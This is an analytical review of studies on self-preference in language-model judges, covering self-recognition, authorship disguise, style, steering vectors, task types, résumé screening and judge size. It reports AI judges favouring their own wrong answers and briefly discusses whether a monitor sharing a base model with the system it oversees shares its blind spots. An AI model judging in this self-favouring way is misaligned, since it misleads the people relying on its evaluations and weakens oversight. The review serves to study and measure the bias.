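In this literature, recognition means only that a model can identify its own text more often than chance. Panickssery and colleagues do not claim that a model has any concept of itself. In their study, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own news summaries from those written by two other models and by people. The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the trained models, self-preference increased linearly with recognition.

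Panickssery and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. They trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or judging length, and these fell on the same line relating recognition to self-preference, so the pattern wasn't limited to models trained on recognition. They also checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified the extra preference, but judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. They still caution that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

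A model asked which text it wrote may just name the one it considers better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of this in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*. They asked up to 21 models two nearly identical questions about pairs of texts: which one they had written, and which was better. Preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the kind of text. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker rivals and did worse than chance against stronger ones. Poor recognition alone would give a score near 50%, but a model that always claims the better text will score below that if the rival's texts are usually better.

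This shortcut doesn't explain all of the recognition. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately models would pick out their own text in a pairwise test against a rival that human voters rated equally. The estimates were above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17 of them. Recognition is weaker when a model sees one text at a time. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models mostly failed when asked whether a single text was theirs, and tended to attribute text to the GPT and Claude families. Giving them a list of possible authors barely helped. A second text gives a model something to compare with, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

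St. Amand and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that recognition can affect preference. They trained three models to identify their own text and then asked them which of two texts was better. The rate at which the models chose their own text rose by a median of 25 percentage points. Because the two questions had almost the same wording, a model could have learned to choose its own text whatever the question. But that explains less well why training could also raise self-preference on AlpacaEval, where the judge ranks answers to ordinary instructions. The experiment shows that added recognition can create bias, but not that recognition causes the bias in untrained judges.

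Pombal and colleagues tested untrained judges by asking nine open-weight models whether each output was their own, then split each judge's own outputs by its answer. On LiveCodeBench, judges were lenient towards their own code when they recognised it (an over-crediting ratio of 1.88) and stricter than usual when they didn't (0.72). The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78), and on IFEval the intervals for the two ratios (1.16 and 1.09) overlapped.

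Recognition predicts the LiveCodeBench gap, but the gap is only a correlation. If judges label code as their own because they rate it as good, the programs they claim will also be the ones they find more convincing, and they will mark more of their failed tests as passed for that reason. A useful check would be how judges treat other models' code that they wrongly label as their own. If they are equally lenient with it, leniency depends more on whether a judge labels the code as its own, or how highly it rates the code, than on whether it wrote the code.

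### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, edited the answers instead of training the judges. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, choosing an option and giving a short reason. Each judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, in both orders, and the researchers dropped verdicts that changed with the order. Among pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63.

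The main test replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms chosen by a model outside the panel. The judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and their recognition fell. The paper gives exact before-and-after figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong | Accuracy at recognising its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
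| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Replacing words with synonyms might have made the answers worse, which would also have turned judges against them. Mahbub and Feng checked this in two ways. Judges that had written neither answer changed their verdicts much less after the same edits. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons of original and edited answers and found no difference in quality. These results make it likely that the edit worked by removing something specific to the judge's own text.

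It is less clear that recognition was the cause. The test borrows from software that detects machine-written text by making small edits and looking for a jump in perplexity, which is larger when the model doing the scoring also wrote the text. Swapping in two synonyms may therefore make an answer less familiar to the model that wrote it while hardly affecting other judges, so a preference for familiar text could produce the same result. The figures in the table don't support recognition as the explanation either. Mistral's verdicts improved the most, by 6.7 points, although it rarely recognised its own text to begin with and its recognition fell by only 1.2 points.

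Mahbub and Feng then removed more of the difference in style by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Both recognition and harmful self-preference rose, whereas self-preference should have fallen further if style were the whole cause. The main remaining difference was the option each answer chose, and the judge sided with the option it had chosen itself. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief", which is the same thing as the repeated mistake. The human check covered the synonyms but not the paraphrases, so part of the rise could come from paraphrases that weakened the rival's correct answer.

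In a further test, the researchers set the judge's style against its belief by having it write a reason for the rival's correct option, while the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) became more willing to choose the correct option when their own reasoning came with it. The two weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, became less willing. Something about the stronger judges' own text therefore outweighed their earlier choice, though they may simply have written better reasons.

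The models divided similarly when Roytburg and colleagues reran the original comparison with the proxy baseline. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points more support than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave theirs less.

Mahbub and Feng repeated the exercise with code. They had an outside model rewrite programs by two Llama judges in a different style, and kept only the rewrites that produced the same output. Against all six rivals, the judges were at least as good as before at rejecting their own faulty programs. In the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, though it still recognised its own code about 14% of the time. The samples are small, but the result suggests that style can affect a verdict even when the judge can't identify its own program.

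### Style, training data and length

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in either an attractive or a humorous style, and removed it from the gold panel for this test. With the attractive style, the DBG score of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, judging against the 70-billion-parameter version, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and the larger model's score fell from 3.3 to 1.4. With the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score against its 72-billion-parameter version fell from 8.4 to 5.9, and the larger model's score fell from 2.0 to 1.2.

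Style seems to account for part of the bias here, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. A strong model that rewrites two answers may also narrow the difference in their quality. Because the DBG score doesn't correct for guessing, a weak judge's score would then drop even if the judge was guessing both before and after the rewrite. The team showed that the rewritten answers kept roughly the same meaning, but this doesn't establish that they still differed as much in quality.

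The same study trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one shared set of conversations. The resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points against each other, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the standard instruction-tuned versions, whose developers had used different data. Shared training probably made the models' answers and standards more alike. The explanations based on familiarity, recognition and shared standards all predict less bias in that case.

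The evidence on length is more mixed. Pombal and colleagues sorted each judge's own outputs into four groups by length. On LiveCodeBench, the over-crediting ratio was 0.90 for the shortest group and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no steady trend. They suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which would make this an effect of uncertainty. Longer programs also tend to answer harder problems, so length itself may not be the cause.

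### Attention and steering

One possible cause of self-preference is attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens as it predicts the next one. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues measured the average attention that two judges, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, gave to their own and each other's answers. Each judge gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them, and the researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference. But both judges gave more attention to the instruction-tuned model's answers, which means the base model attended less to its own answers than to the other model's. The study covered only two closely related models, and it shows only a correlation because the researchers did not alter the attention to test its effect.

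In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), researchers calculated the average difference between a judge's internal activations in biased and unbiased verdicts, then added it back as a "steering vector" while the judge worked. This shifted the judge's self-preference, which suggests that the model represents the tendency in a fairly simple, adjustable form. The result doesn't show whether the vector represents recognition, familiarity or agreement with an earlier answer. According to Mahbub and Feng, steering also reversed about half of the judge's correct choices of its own answers, so the vector seems to affect legitimate as well as harmful self-preference.

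### Changing only the label

Changing the author label on a text can separate familiarity from recognition, because the text and its perplexity stay the same. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries from two collections of news articles. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference for either model on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

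*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found a more consistent effect. Judges gave their own selections of story constraints an average score of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the source, and 4.60 when it named another model. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the content was identical. The result shows that judges respond to authorship labels, but not that they infer authorship in a blind comparison.

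Ansari and colleagues got the opposite result with medical answers. If recognition caused self-preference, revealing which model had written each answer should have strengthened the bias, but it reduced it by about 8%. If the judges had already recognised their own answers, the names would have made no difference, so that can't explain the fall. Developers may have trained recent models to avoid open favouritism, though the study doesn't test this. Most of the bias was there with or without the names, so hiding them is a weak safeguard.

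## Subjective writing, factual questions and checkable reasoning

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the common belief that self-preference is large in subjective work, such as fiction or advice, and small where someone can check the answers. Researchers often share this belief. Roytburg and colleagues find it unsurprising that the bias nearly disappears in mathematics and code, and Yang and colleagues suggest that open-ended writing makes models more prone to favour their own creative output. Part of the problem is that "task type" combines three things that don't always occur together.

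Tasks differ in three ways that can affect self-preference. The first is whether anyone can verify the answer. Calendar rules determine how many days February 2100 will have, but no rule determines which of two bedtime stories is better. The second is whether the particular judge can verify it. A judge that treats every fourth year as a leap year can't check the February answer, even though other judges can. The third is how much the style of the answers varies. Two correct answers to the February question will look much alike, while two explanations of leap years for a child may contain the same facts in very different words, which gives a judge that favours familiar wording more differences to respond to.

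Tests can show whether a program works, but a judge that only reads the program can't run them. Two working programs may also look very different.

### One baseline across eight kinds of task

Roytburg and colleagues made the broadest comparison, applying their proxy baseline to nine datasets. The table averages their results for each judge and combines two collections of news summaries. The excess is how much more probability a judge gives its own inferior answer than other models' inferior answers to the same question.

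| Task | Listed sample per judge | Probability given to own inferior answer | Excess (points) | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 20–144 | 39.4% | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 45–147 | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| MMLU (factual multiple choice) | 50–210 | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 2,146–2,341 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 324–2,261 | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 of 8 |
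| German-to-English translation | 147–690 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 of 3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 283–559 | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 of 3 |
| News summaries | 59–173 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 of 4 |

The excess nearly disappears on MATH500, where seven of the 11 judges ended at or below zero (the paper's text gives five, but its detailed results show seven) and only the two largest Qwen2.5 judges kept a significant excess. But the samples are small. Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 just missed significance with 29 wrong answers, while its excess of only 4.9 points on AlpacaEval was highly significant with a listed sample of 2,261. Counting significant results may therefore understate self-preference in mathematics.

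Repeated answers are a problem in the larger samples. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues built their AlpacaEval data from 500 instructions, and Qwen2.5-3B faced only one rival, yet its listed sample is 1,370. Some answers must have been counted more than once, perhaps once for each proxy. If the significance tests treat those repeats as independent, small effects on the open-ended tasks will look more certain than they are.

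The excess also varies widely with the choice of rival. On MATH500, Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 15.7 points against Mistral Small and −31.7 against Phi-3.5 Mini. Much of this difference is probably noise, since the judge made only 50 relevant mistakes in total.

### Why factual questions behave differently from mathematics

MMLU has the clearest right answers of any task in the table, with one correct option per question, but its average excess is still larger than AlpacaEval's. Seven of the 11 judges on MMLU significantly favoured their own wrong answers, including Llama 3.3 70B by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3 points.

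Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models learn persuasive styles in training and respond to the same styles when they judge. Another possible explanation is that a judge lacks the knowledge to recognise its own mistakes. It may still notice a slip in its own worked mathematics solution, because it can check the steps. An answer about a historical date often has no steps to check, so the judge has to rely on the same memory that produced the mistake.

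The raw figures fit this second explanation. A judge that guesses gives its own answer 50% on average. Six of the 11 judges gave their own wrong answers more than 50% on MMLU, but only one did on MATH500. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own wrong factual answers 67.6% and other models' 50.5%, which looks more like a firm false belief than guessing. Roytburg's team reported its check with matching wrong answers only as an average across mathematics, facts and code, so the check can't show how much of the MMLU excess comes from repeated mistakes.

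The wording of the prompts may matter too. For mathematics and facts, judges had to pick the answer of better quality, and the prompt didn't mention correctness. For code, they had to pick the more accurate function. A judge that preferred a well-explained wrong answer to an unexplained correct one was therefore arguably following its instructions on the factual questions (MMLU), but not on the coding problems (MBPP+).

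Results against very weak rivals suggest that presentation does influence these verdicts. When Llama 3.2 1B had the right MMLU answer, Qwen2.5-32B's preference for its own wrong answer was still 99.9%. Its preference for other models' wrong answers over Llama's correct ones was about 91%, so it strongly favoured wrong answers even when it had not written them. When GPT-4o had the right answer, Qwen's preference for its own wrong answer was only 46.3%.

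Code is also less safe from self-preference than is commonly believed. Seven of 11 judges showed significant excess self-preference on MBPP+, a coding benchmark. Being able to check an answer guards against this bias only if the judge does the check. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference can persist when a program could settle every criterion.

All these figures come from questions the judge had already failed to answer correctly, so they are weak evidence of how a judge treats problems it can solve. Those are the problems people usually have in mind when they call mathematics safe.

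### Open-ended tasks and the source of the labels

Roytburg and colleagues report average relative falls in raw self-preference of 79% on AlpacaEval, 83% on translation and 68% on TruthfulQA, compared with 99% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500. But the tasks define an "inferior" answer differently. In mathematics, a known result settles which answer is wrong, whereas on the other three tasks the label comes from the majority vote of three other models.

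Labels of this kind can make a difference in stylistic preference look like self-preference. Suppose Alder writes and prefers short answers, while the three labelling models prefer long ones. The labelling models will mark down many of Alder's answers for being short. When Alder judges, it will choose those answers over longer ones, and it may prefer them to a proxy's longer losing answer. The baseline records an excess, even though Alder would choose the same short text whoever wrote it. This confusion is less likely in mathematics, where the correctness of a result doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

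TruthfulQA has the highest average excess in the table. It fits poorly in the subjective group because the prompt asked judges which response was more truthful and less misleading, which is a factual judgement. Together with the MMLU results, this suggests that self-preference is not reliably small on factual questions.

News summaries, which GPT-5 labelled, show the opposite result, a negative excess. This is weak evidence that judges disfavour their own summaries, because the newer proxy models may simply have written better losing summaries. *Manipulating self preference in LLMs* describes an earlier experiment on 1,000 news articles, in which Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 chose their own summaries over those of another model or a person on a large majority of prompts. The experiment kept only confident verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the summaries changed. It did not control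 for quality, so its high rate of self-choice is compatible with a negative excess. Neither result establishes how much favouritism summarisation produces.

### Writing, information and explanation

Yang and colleagues divided their 100 AlpacaEval prompts by type and analysed the three types with enough examples: 36 prompts that asked for a piece of text, 34 for information and 16 for an explanation. They report that text generation produced significant positive bias in the most judges, 10 of 20, but that the bias in those judges was the weakest on average, at 0.17. Eight judges showed significant positive bias on information prompts, with an average of 0.21, and seven did on explanation prompts, with an average of 0.25. These averages exclude judges that were neutral or biased against their own answers.

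These figures are not safe to use because the paper's two sets of results by task type disagree. One set covers all 20 judges and the other only those with significant positive bias. For text generation, the bias of Qwen3-235B-Thinking is 0.86 in the full list and 0.336 in the shorter one, and that of Gemma 3 27B is −0.12 and 0.117 respectively. For several judges, the figures for information and explanation appear to be swapped.

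Neither set of figures fits Qwen3-235B-Thinking's overall result of 0.124. The three task types make up 86 of the 100 prompts. If every prompt carried about the same weight, the remaining 14 would need an average bias of about −1.7 to produce that result, even with the smaller set of figures, and the measure can't go below −1.

The overall figures for each judge are more reliable because they don't depend on the task breakdown. They count against the first half of the common belief, since every prompt came from a benchmark of open-ended instructions, yet nine of the 20 judges significantly disfavoured their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two judges with the largest overall bias, favour themselves on all three task types in both sets of results. But the study gives no reliable ranking of writing, information and explanation by strength of self-preference.

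### Résumés

Some of the largest measurements of self-preference come from professional writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested what happens when an applicant and an employer use the same model. They took 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building site, covering 24 occupations and all written before language models became common. They removed the executive summary, the short paragraph at the top, from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest.

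Nine models then acted as judges. Each saw two summaries for the same person, its own and a rival's, and chose the stronger candidate. The researchers randomised the order of the summaries but did not show each pair in both orders.

The bias measure is the rate at which a judge picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the other. An even-handed judge scores 0 and a judge that always picks its own summary scores 100. When the other summary was written by a person, eight of the nine judges favoured their own, by 26 to 98 points. Xu and colleagues describe a judge with a 98-point gap as "98% more likely" to choose its own text, which understates the bias, because such a judge picks its own summary 99 times out of 100.

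The gap might mean only that the models write better summaries, so the team controlled for quality in two ways. The first was a regression that compared the two summaries in each pair on measurable features, including length, word choice, tone, and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining effect of the judge having written a summary, then

bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

GPT-4o's β was 2.305, which corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of its own summary, or 91% against 9%. The difference is a bias of 82 percentage points. After this control, the larger judges' bias against human text ranged from 67 to 82 points, while Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant bias.

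The other control used 18 human annotators, who compared summaries without knowing who had written them. Three annotators judged each of the six author pairings, and each annotator compared 30 pairs of summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the human-written ones, even where the annotators preferred the human-written version.

Both controls are weaker than they appear. A regression on word counts and tone can't capture everything that makes a summary good. The design also gave the model's summary an advantage in content. In one sample, the person wrote about wanting a customer service job and having a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version, drawn from the whole résumé, mentioned a degree, fluency in two languages, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge was given only the two summaries, with no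 indication that both described someone with the same degree and jobs, so choosing the candidate with more visible qualifications was reasonable.

Unlike the judge, the annotators had a link to the full résumé and were asked to pick the summary that represented it more effectively. Their disagreements with the judge could therefore come from the different instructions or the information the judge lacked, as well as from bias.

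To deal with the content problem, Xu and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which each model polished the person's own summary without adding or removing claims. After the regression control, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 49 points and Qwen2.5-72B's from 78 to 47, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell only from 79 to 69. For some judges, much of the original bias therefore seems to have come from how the models built the summaries. The remaining bias is still large, but the models were told to make the text clearer and may well have done so.

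### Human rivals and model rivals

The effect is much smaller when the rival is another model. These figures, calculated from the coefficients in the main résumé experiment, show each judge's bias after the regression control:

| Judge | Against a human | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama 3.3 70B | Against DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | – | 4.9 | −17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.9 | −3.4 | – | 1.9 |
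| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6 | 12.0 | 15.5 | – |

Only DeepSeek-V3 significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's. It preferred them to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o partly agreed, also preferring DeepSeek-V3's. When the two judges in a comparison pick the same winner, a shared view of quality or style explains the result better than self-preference. The same happened with the polished summaries, where Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own versions to GPT-4o's by 33 points and GPT-4o also preferred Llama's, by 25. Measured against the human annotators' verdicts, none of the three judges had a significant bias towards itself over another model.

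The gap may be so much larger against people because model-written summaries resemble one another. They are all fluent, fairly uniform in length and full of stock phrases such as "results-driven professional". The human summaries ranged from 3 words to 1,216, and some contained typing errors or stated what the applicant wanted instead of what the applicant had done. A judge that prefers standard professional prose would choose almost any model's text over many of these.

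The experiment never paired another model's summary with the human one, so it can't separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for machine-written text. GPT-4o's verdicts suggest a preference for machine-written text. Before any control for quality, it almost always preferred its own summaries to the human ones, but it chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own about 70% of the time. If its preferences are at all consistent, it would also choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over the human ones by a wide margin. A direct test would measure GPT-4o's bias towards DeepSeek-V3's summaries over the human ones and subtract it from the bias towards its own.

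The study's hiring simulation has the same gap. In each run, a judge shortlisted four of ten summaries, five written by people and five that it had written for the same candidates. Its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues present this as the benefit to candidates of using the same model as the employer, but the pools contained no summaries by other models, so any capable model could equally have given candidates this advantage.

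They also tested two remedies. Telling the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. The instruction concerned AI authorship in general, so its success doesn't show that the judges had recognised their own writing. The other remedy added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, to each main judge and took a majority vote. That cut the bias of the three main judges to between 23 and 30 points. But the small models had shown little preference either way, and if both had voted by coin toss, the panel's bias would have been half the main judge's. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from adding random votes.

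In tests on news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found that models favoured their own summaries most when the alternatives were written by people. Studies of summaries and résumés often compare a model's writing with people's, while the studies of mathematics, facts and code described here compare models only with other models. This difference may partly explain the common belief that self-preference is stronger in subjective work.

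### Stories

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had language models trained to have different characters evaluate the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Fiction should be a good place to find self-preference, because there is no correct story and style varies widely.

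These two findings are compatible because judges can differ in taste without favouring any author. Suppose a stern judge gives every story a 5 and a cheerful judge gives every story a 7. The judge's character strongly affects the score, but neither judge favours stories by models like itself. Self-preference appears only if the gap between their scores depends on the author, for example if the stern judge gives a 6 to stories by stern models and a 5 to the rest, while the cheerful judge still gives every story a 7.

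Garg also found that sharing a model family didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. Garg ran the test to find out whether a monitor built on the same base model as the system it oversees would share that system's values and blind spots. For stories, choosing a judge with a different character seems to change the scores more than choosing one from a different family removes favouritism. The result agrees with the experiment on story constraints, in which self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made each selection. Subjectivity alone doesn't seem to produce a large bias.

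### What survives of the common belief

Most comparisons between task types change the judges along with the task. Three small judges in the data from Roytburg and colleagues handled both kinds, which makes them the fairest test available. The figures are each judge's excess self-preference in percentage points:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | AlpacaEval | Translation | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
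| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 11.0 |

Average self-preference was 1.0 to 2.5 points on the checkable tasks and 4.8 to 11.5 on the others, which supports the common belief that models favour their own answers less when those answers can be checked. Llama and Gemma clearly follow this pattern. Qwen doesn't, since it favoured itself more on mathematics than on AlpacaEval or translation, although its negative result on the QuALITY reading questions (−6.5) fits the pattern.

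The opponents still differ between the two halves of the table. Gemma's 22.9 on AlpacaEval comes from only two opponents. One was the version of Gemma 2 9B without instruction training, against which Gemma's excess was 32.5 points. An untuned model writes very differently from a chat assistant, so this may be a milder case of what happens with human opponents. The prompts also differed, in that judges could declare a tie on the checkable tasks but had to pick a winner on the others.

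So the belief is true on average for these judges, but it isn't a reliable rule for deciding where to trust one. The MMLU results show that a judge can favour its own answers even on questions with a fixed correct answer, if it doesn't know that answer. In the story results, favouritism can be small even though there is no correct answer.

Checkable tasks can also look safe in practice because a strong judge rarely deserves to lose on them, and favouritism can raise its score only on comparisons it deserves to lose. If such a judge deserves to lose 4% of its mathematics comparisons, and its excess self-preference on those is 20 percentage points, its overall win rate rises by 0.8 points. If it deserves to lose half of its comparisons on open-ended instructions, an excess of only 7 points raises its win rate there by 3.5 points. Its favouritism is almost three times as strong in mathematics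 but distorts the ranking less.

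## Size, ability and family of the judge

A stronger judge gives fewer wrong answers of its own, so favouritism has fewer chances to change a result. But it doesn't necessarily favour its remaining wrong answers any less. Studies that seem to disagree about judge size have often measured either how often favouritism changes a result or how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answers, but not both.

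### More accurate overall

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues compared how well their 11 judges solved problems with how well they judged answers. They measured judging accuracy by how often a judge picked the correct answer from pairs with exactly one correct answer. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Stronger models also chose their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. On MATH500, when the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answers, about 95–97% of those choices were legitimate, compared with 52% for Llama 3.2 3B.

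The test's design creates part of the link between solving and judging, because every pair contained the judge's own answer. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was right, so its judging accuracy would rise with its problem-solving ability even without reading the answers. When the other answer came from GPT-4o, which was often correct, the advantage of larger judges shrank or reversed. Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct MMLU answer in 60.4% of these pairs and Qwen2.5-7B in 74.8%. But this comparison overstates how well weak judges can judge, because they can score well just by picking the stronger model's answer.

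A cleaner test of judging ability has judges compare answers they mostly didn't write. The competence check by Yang and colleagues comes close, since each judge compared 100 pairs of answers of clearly unequal quality, drawn from all 20 models. Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer 51% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 77% and Llama 3.3 70B 84%. Larger models seem to be better judges, at least up to a point.

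### More biased when wrong

Larger judges are often more likely to pick their own answer when it is wrong. The table shows the harmful propensity that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured for each judge, followed by the excess self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found when they reran the experiment with their proxy baseline. The two figures are on different scales, so their difference is meaningless.

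| Judge | MATH500: harmful / excess | MMLU: harmful / excess | MBPP+: harmful / excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% / −1.5 | 53.7% / 2.8 | 46.6% / −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% / 9.4 | 63.6% / 10.3 | 47.7% / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% / −2.8 | 68.4% / 12.9 | 53.6% / 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% / 12.4 | 76.0% / 17.1 | 50.2% / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% / 20.0 | 73.5% / 19.3 | 62.7% / 10.3 |
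| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7% / −5.1 | 30.1% / −12.6 | 44.4% / −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% / −4.7 | 48.1% / 0.3 | 65.4% / 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% / −2.1 | 52.2% / 7.3 | 67.6% / 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% / −3.8 | 73.4% / 23.3 | 44.1% / 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5% / −1.6 | 47.6% / −5.9 | 41.8% / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6% / 1.4 | 46.9% / 0.9 | 39.6% / 8.4 |

The harmful propensity rises with size most clearly within the Qwen family. On MATH500, it barely changes with size among the Llama judges, and even the smallest Qwen judge has a higher rate than any Llama judge. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters also differ in this rate by more than 20 points on both MMLU and MBPP+. Size is therefore only one influence on the rate, and perhaps not the largest.

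The best-known figure, 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, is an unweighted average over seven rivals. The judge chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Weak rivals seldom solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B misses, so some of the 100% rates probably come from very few problems, yet each counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o.

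A different problem is that the figures for small judges seem inconsistent. Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on six of the 500 mathematics problems (1.2%), but its harmful propensity against GPT-4o was 36.3%. Both figures can be right only if GPT-4o solved no more than 16 problems that Qwen2.5-3B missed, which seems far too few for models so different in ability. If Qwen2.5-3B's true harmful propensity is lower, harmful propensity rises more steeply with judge size than it appears to in the table.

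Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as overconfidence, meaning that more capable models are more confident in their own answers, even wrong ones. But the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answers can also rise because a stronger model gets a different mix of questions wrong. Suppose a small model misses 60 questions out of 100. On 50 of them it was guessing, and as judge it picks its own answer half the time. On the other 10 it has learned something false, and it picks its own answer 90% of the time. Its overall rate is 34 out of 60, or 57%. A larger model that has learned the answers to the 50 but makes the same 10 errors has a rate of 90%, even though it judges those 10 questions just as the small model does.

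### Adding up the damage

In this invented example, a small and a large judge each compare their own answers with a rival's on 1,000 questions where exactly one answer is correct.

| | Small judge | Large judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons it deserves to lose | 600 | 100 |
| How often it picks its own wrong answer | 40% | 80% |
| Undeserved wins | 240 | 80 |
| How often it picks another model's wrong answer | 38% | 65% |
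| Excess self-preference | 2 points | 15 points |
| Undeserved wins due to the excess | 12 | 15 |

When its own answer is wrong, the large judge is twice as likely as the small one to pick it. But it makes so many fewer mistakes that it awards itself only a third as many undeserved wins, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants fewer wrong verdicts. The number of wins due to favouritism still rises slightly, from 12 to 15, because the increase in such wins per mistake outweighs the drop in mistakes.

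The MMLU results of Roytburg and colleagues follow a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B has 111 listed mistakes and gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 52.8%, or about 59 undeserved wins. Qwen2.5-72B has 50 listed mistakes and an average of 62.0%, or 31 undeserved wins. The number of wins due to the excess hardly changes, at about 11 for the smaller judge and 10 for the larger. These totals are rough, because the listed mistakes may not include every mistake each model made.

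The number of undeserved wins also depends on the rival's strength. Against an equally strong model, the large judge in the example might deserve to lose 500 of the 1,000 comparisons. If it still picked its own answer in 80% of those, it would gain 400 undeserved wins. But the rate may be lower against a strong rival. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong MMLU answer 73.5% of the time on average but only 20.7% against GPT-4o. People who rank leading models should therefore measure a judge's bias against rivals of similar strength, since an average that includes weak rivals can overstate or understate the effect.

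### What the proxy baseline leaves

Under the proxy baseline, Qwen2.5-72B has an excess of 20.0 points on MATH500, the largest of any judge on that benchmark. This figure is based on only 20 mistakes, and the reported significance level implies a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. The data are therefore good evidence of some bias but give only a rough estimate of its size.

Weak rivals inflate the raw rate here, as they did for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU. When Mistral 7B had the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 99.6% and other models' wrong answers about 95%. When GPT-4o had the correct answer, the figures were 40.6% and about 18%. The raw rate was much lower against GPT-4o, but more of it was favouritism, because the gap between the two figures was about 23 percentage points rather than 5.

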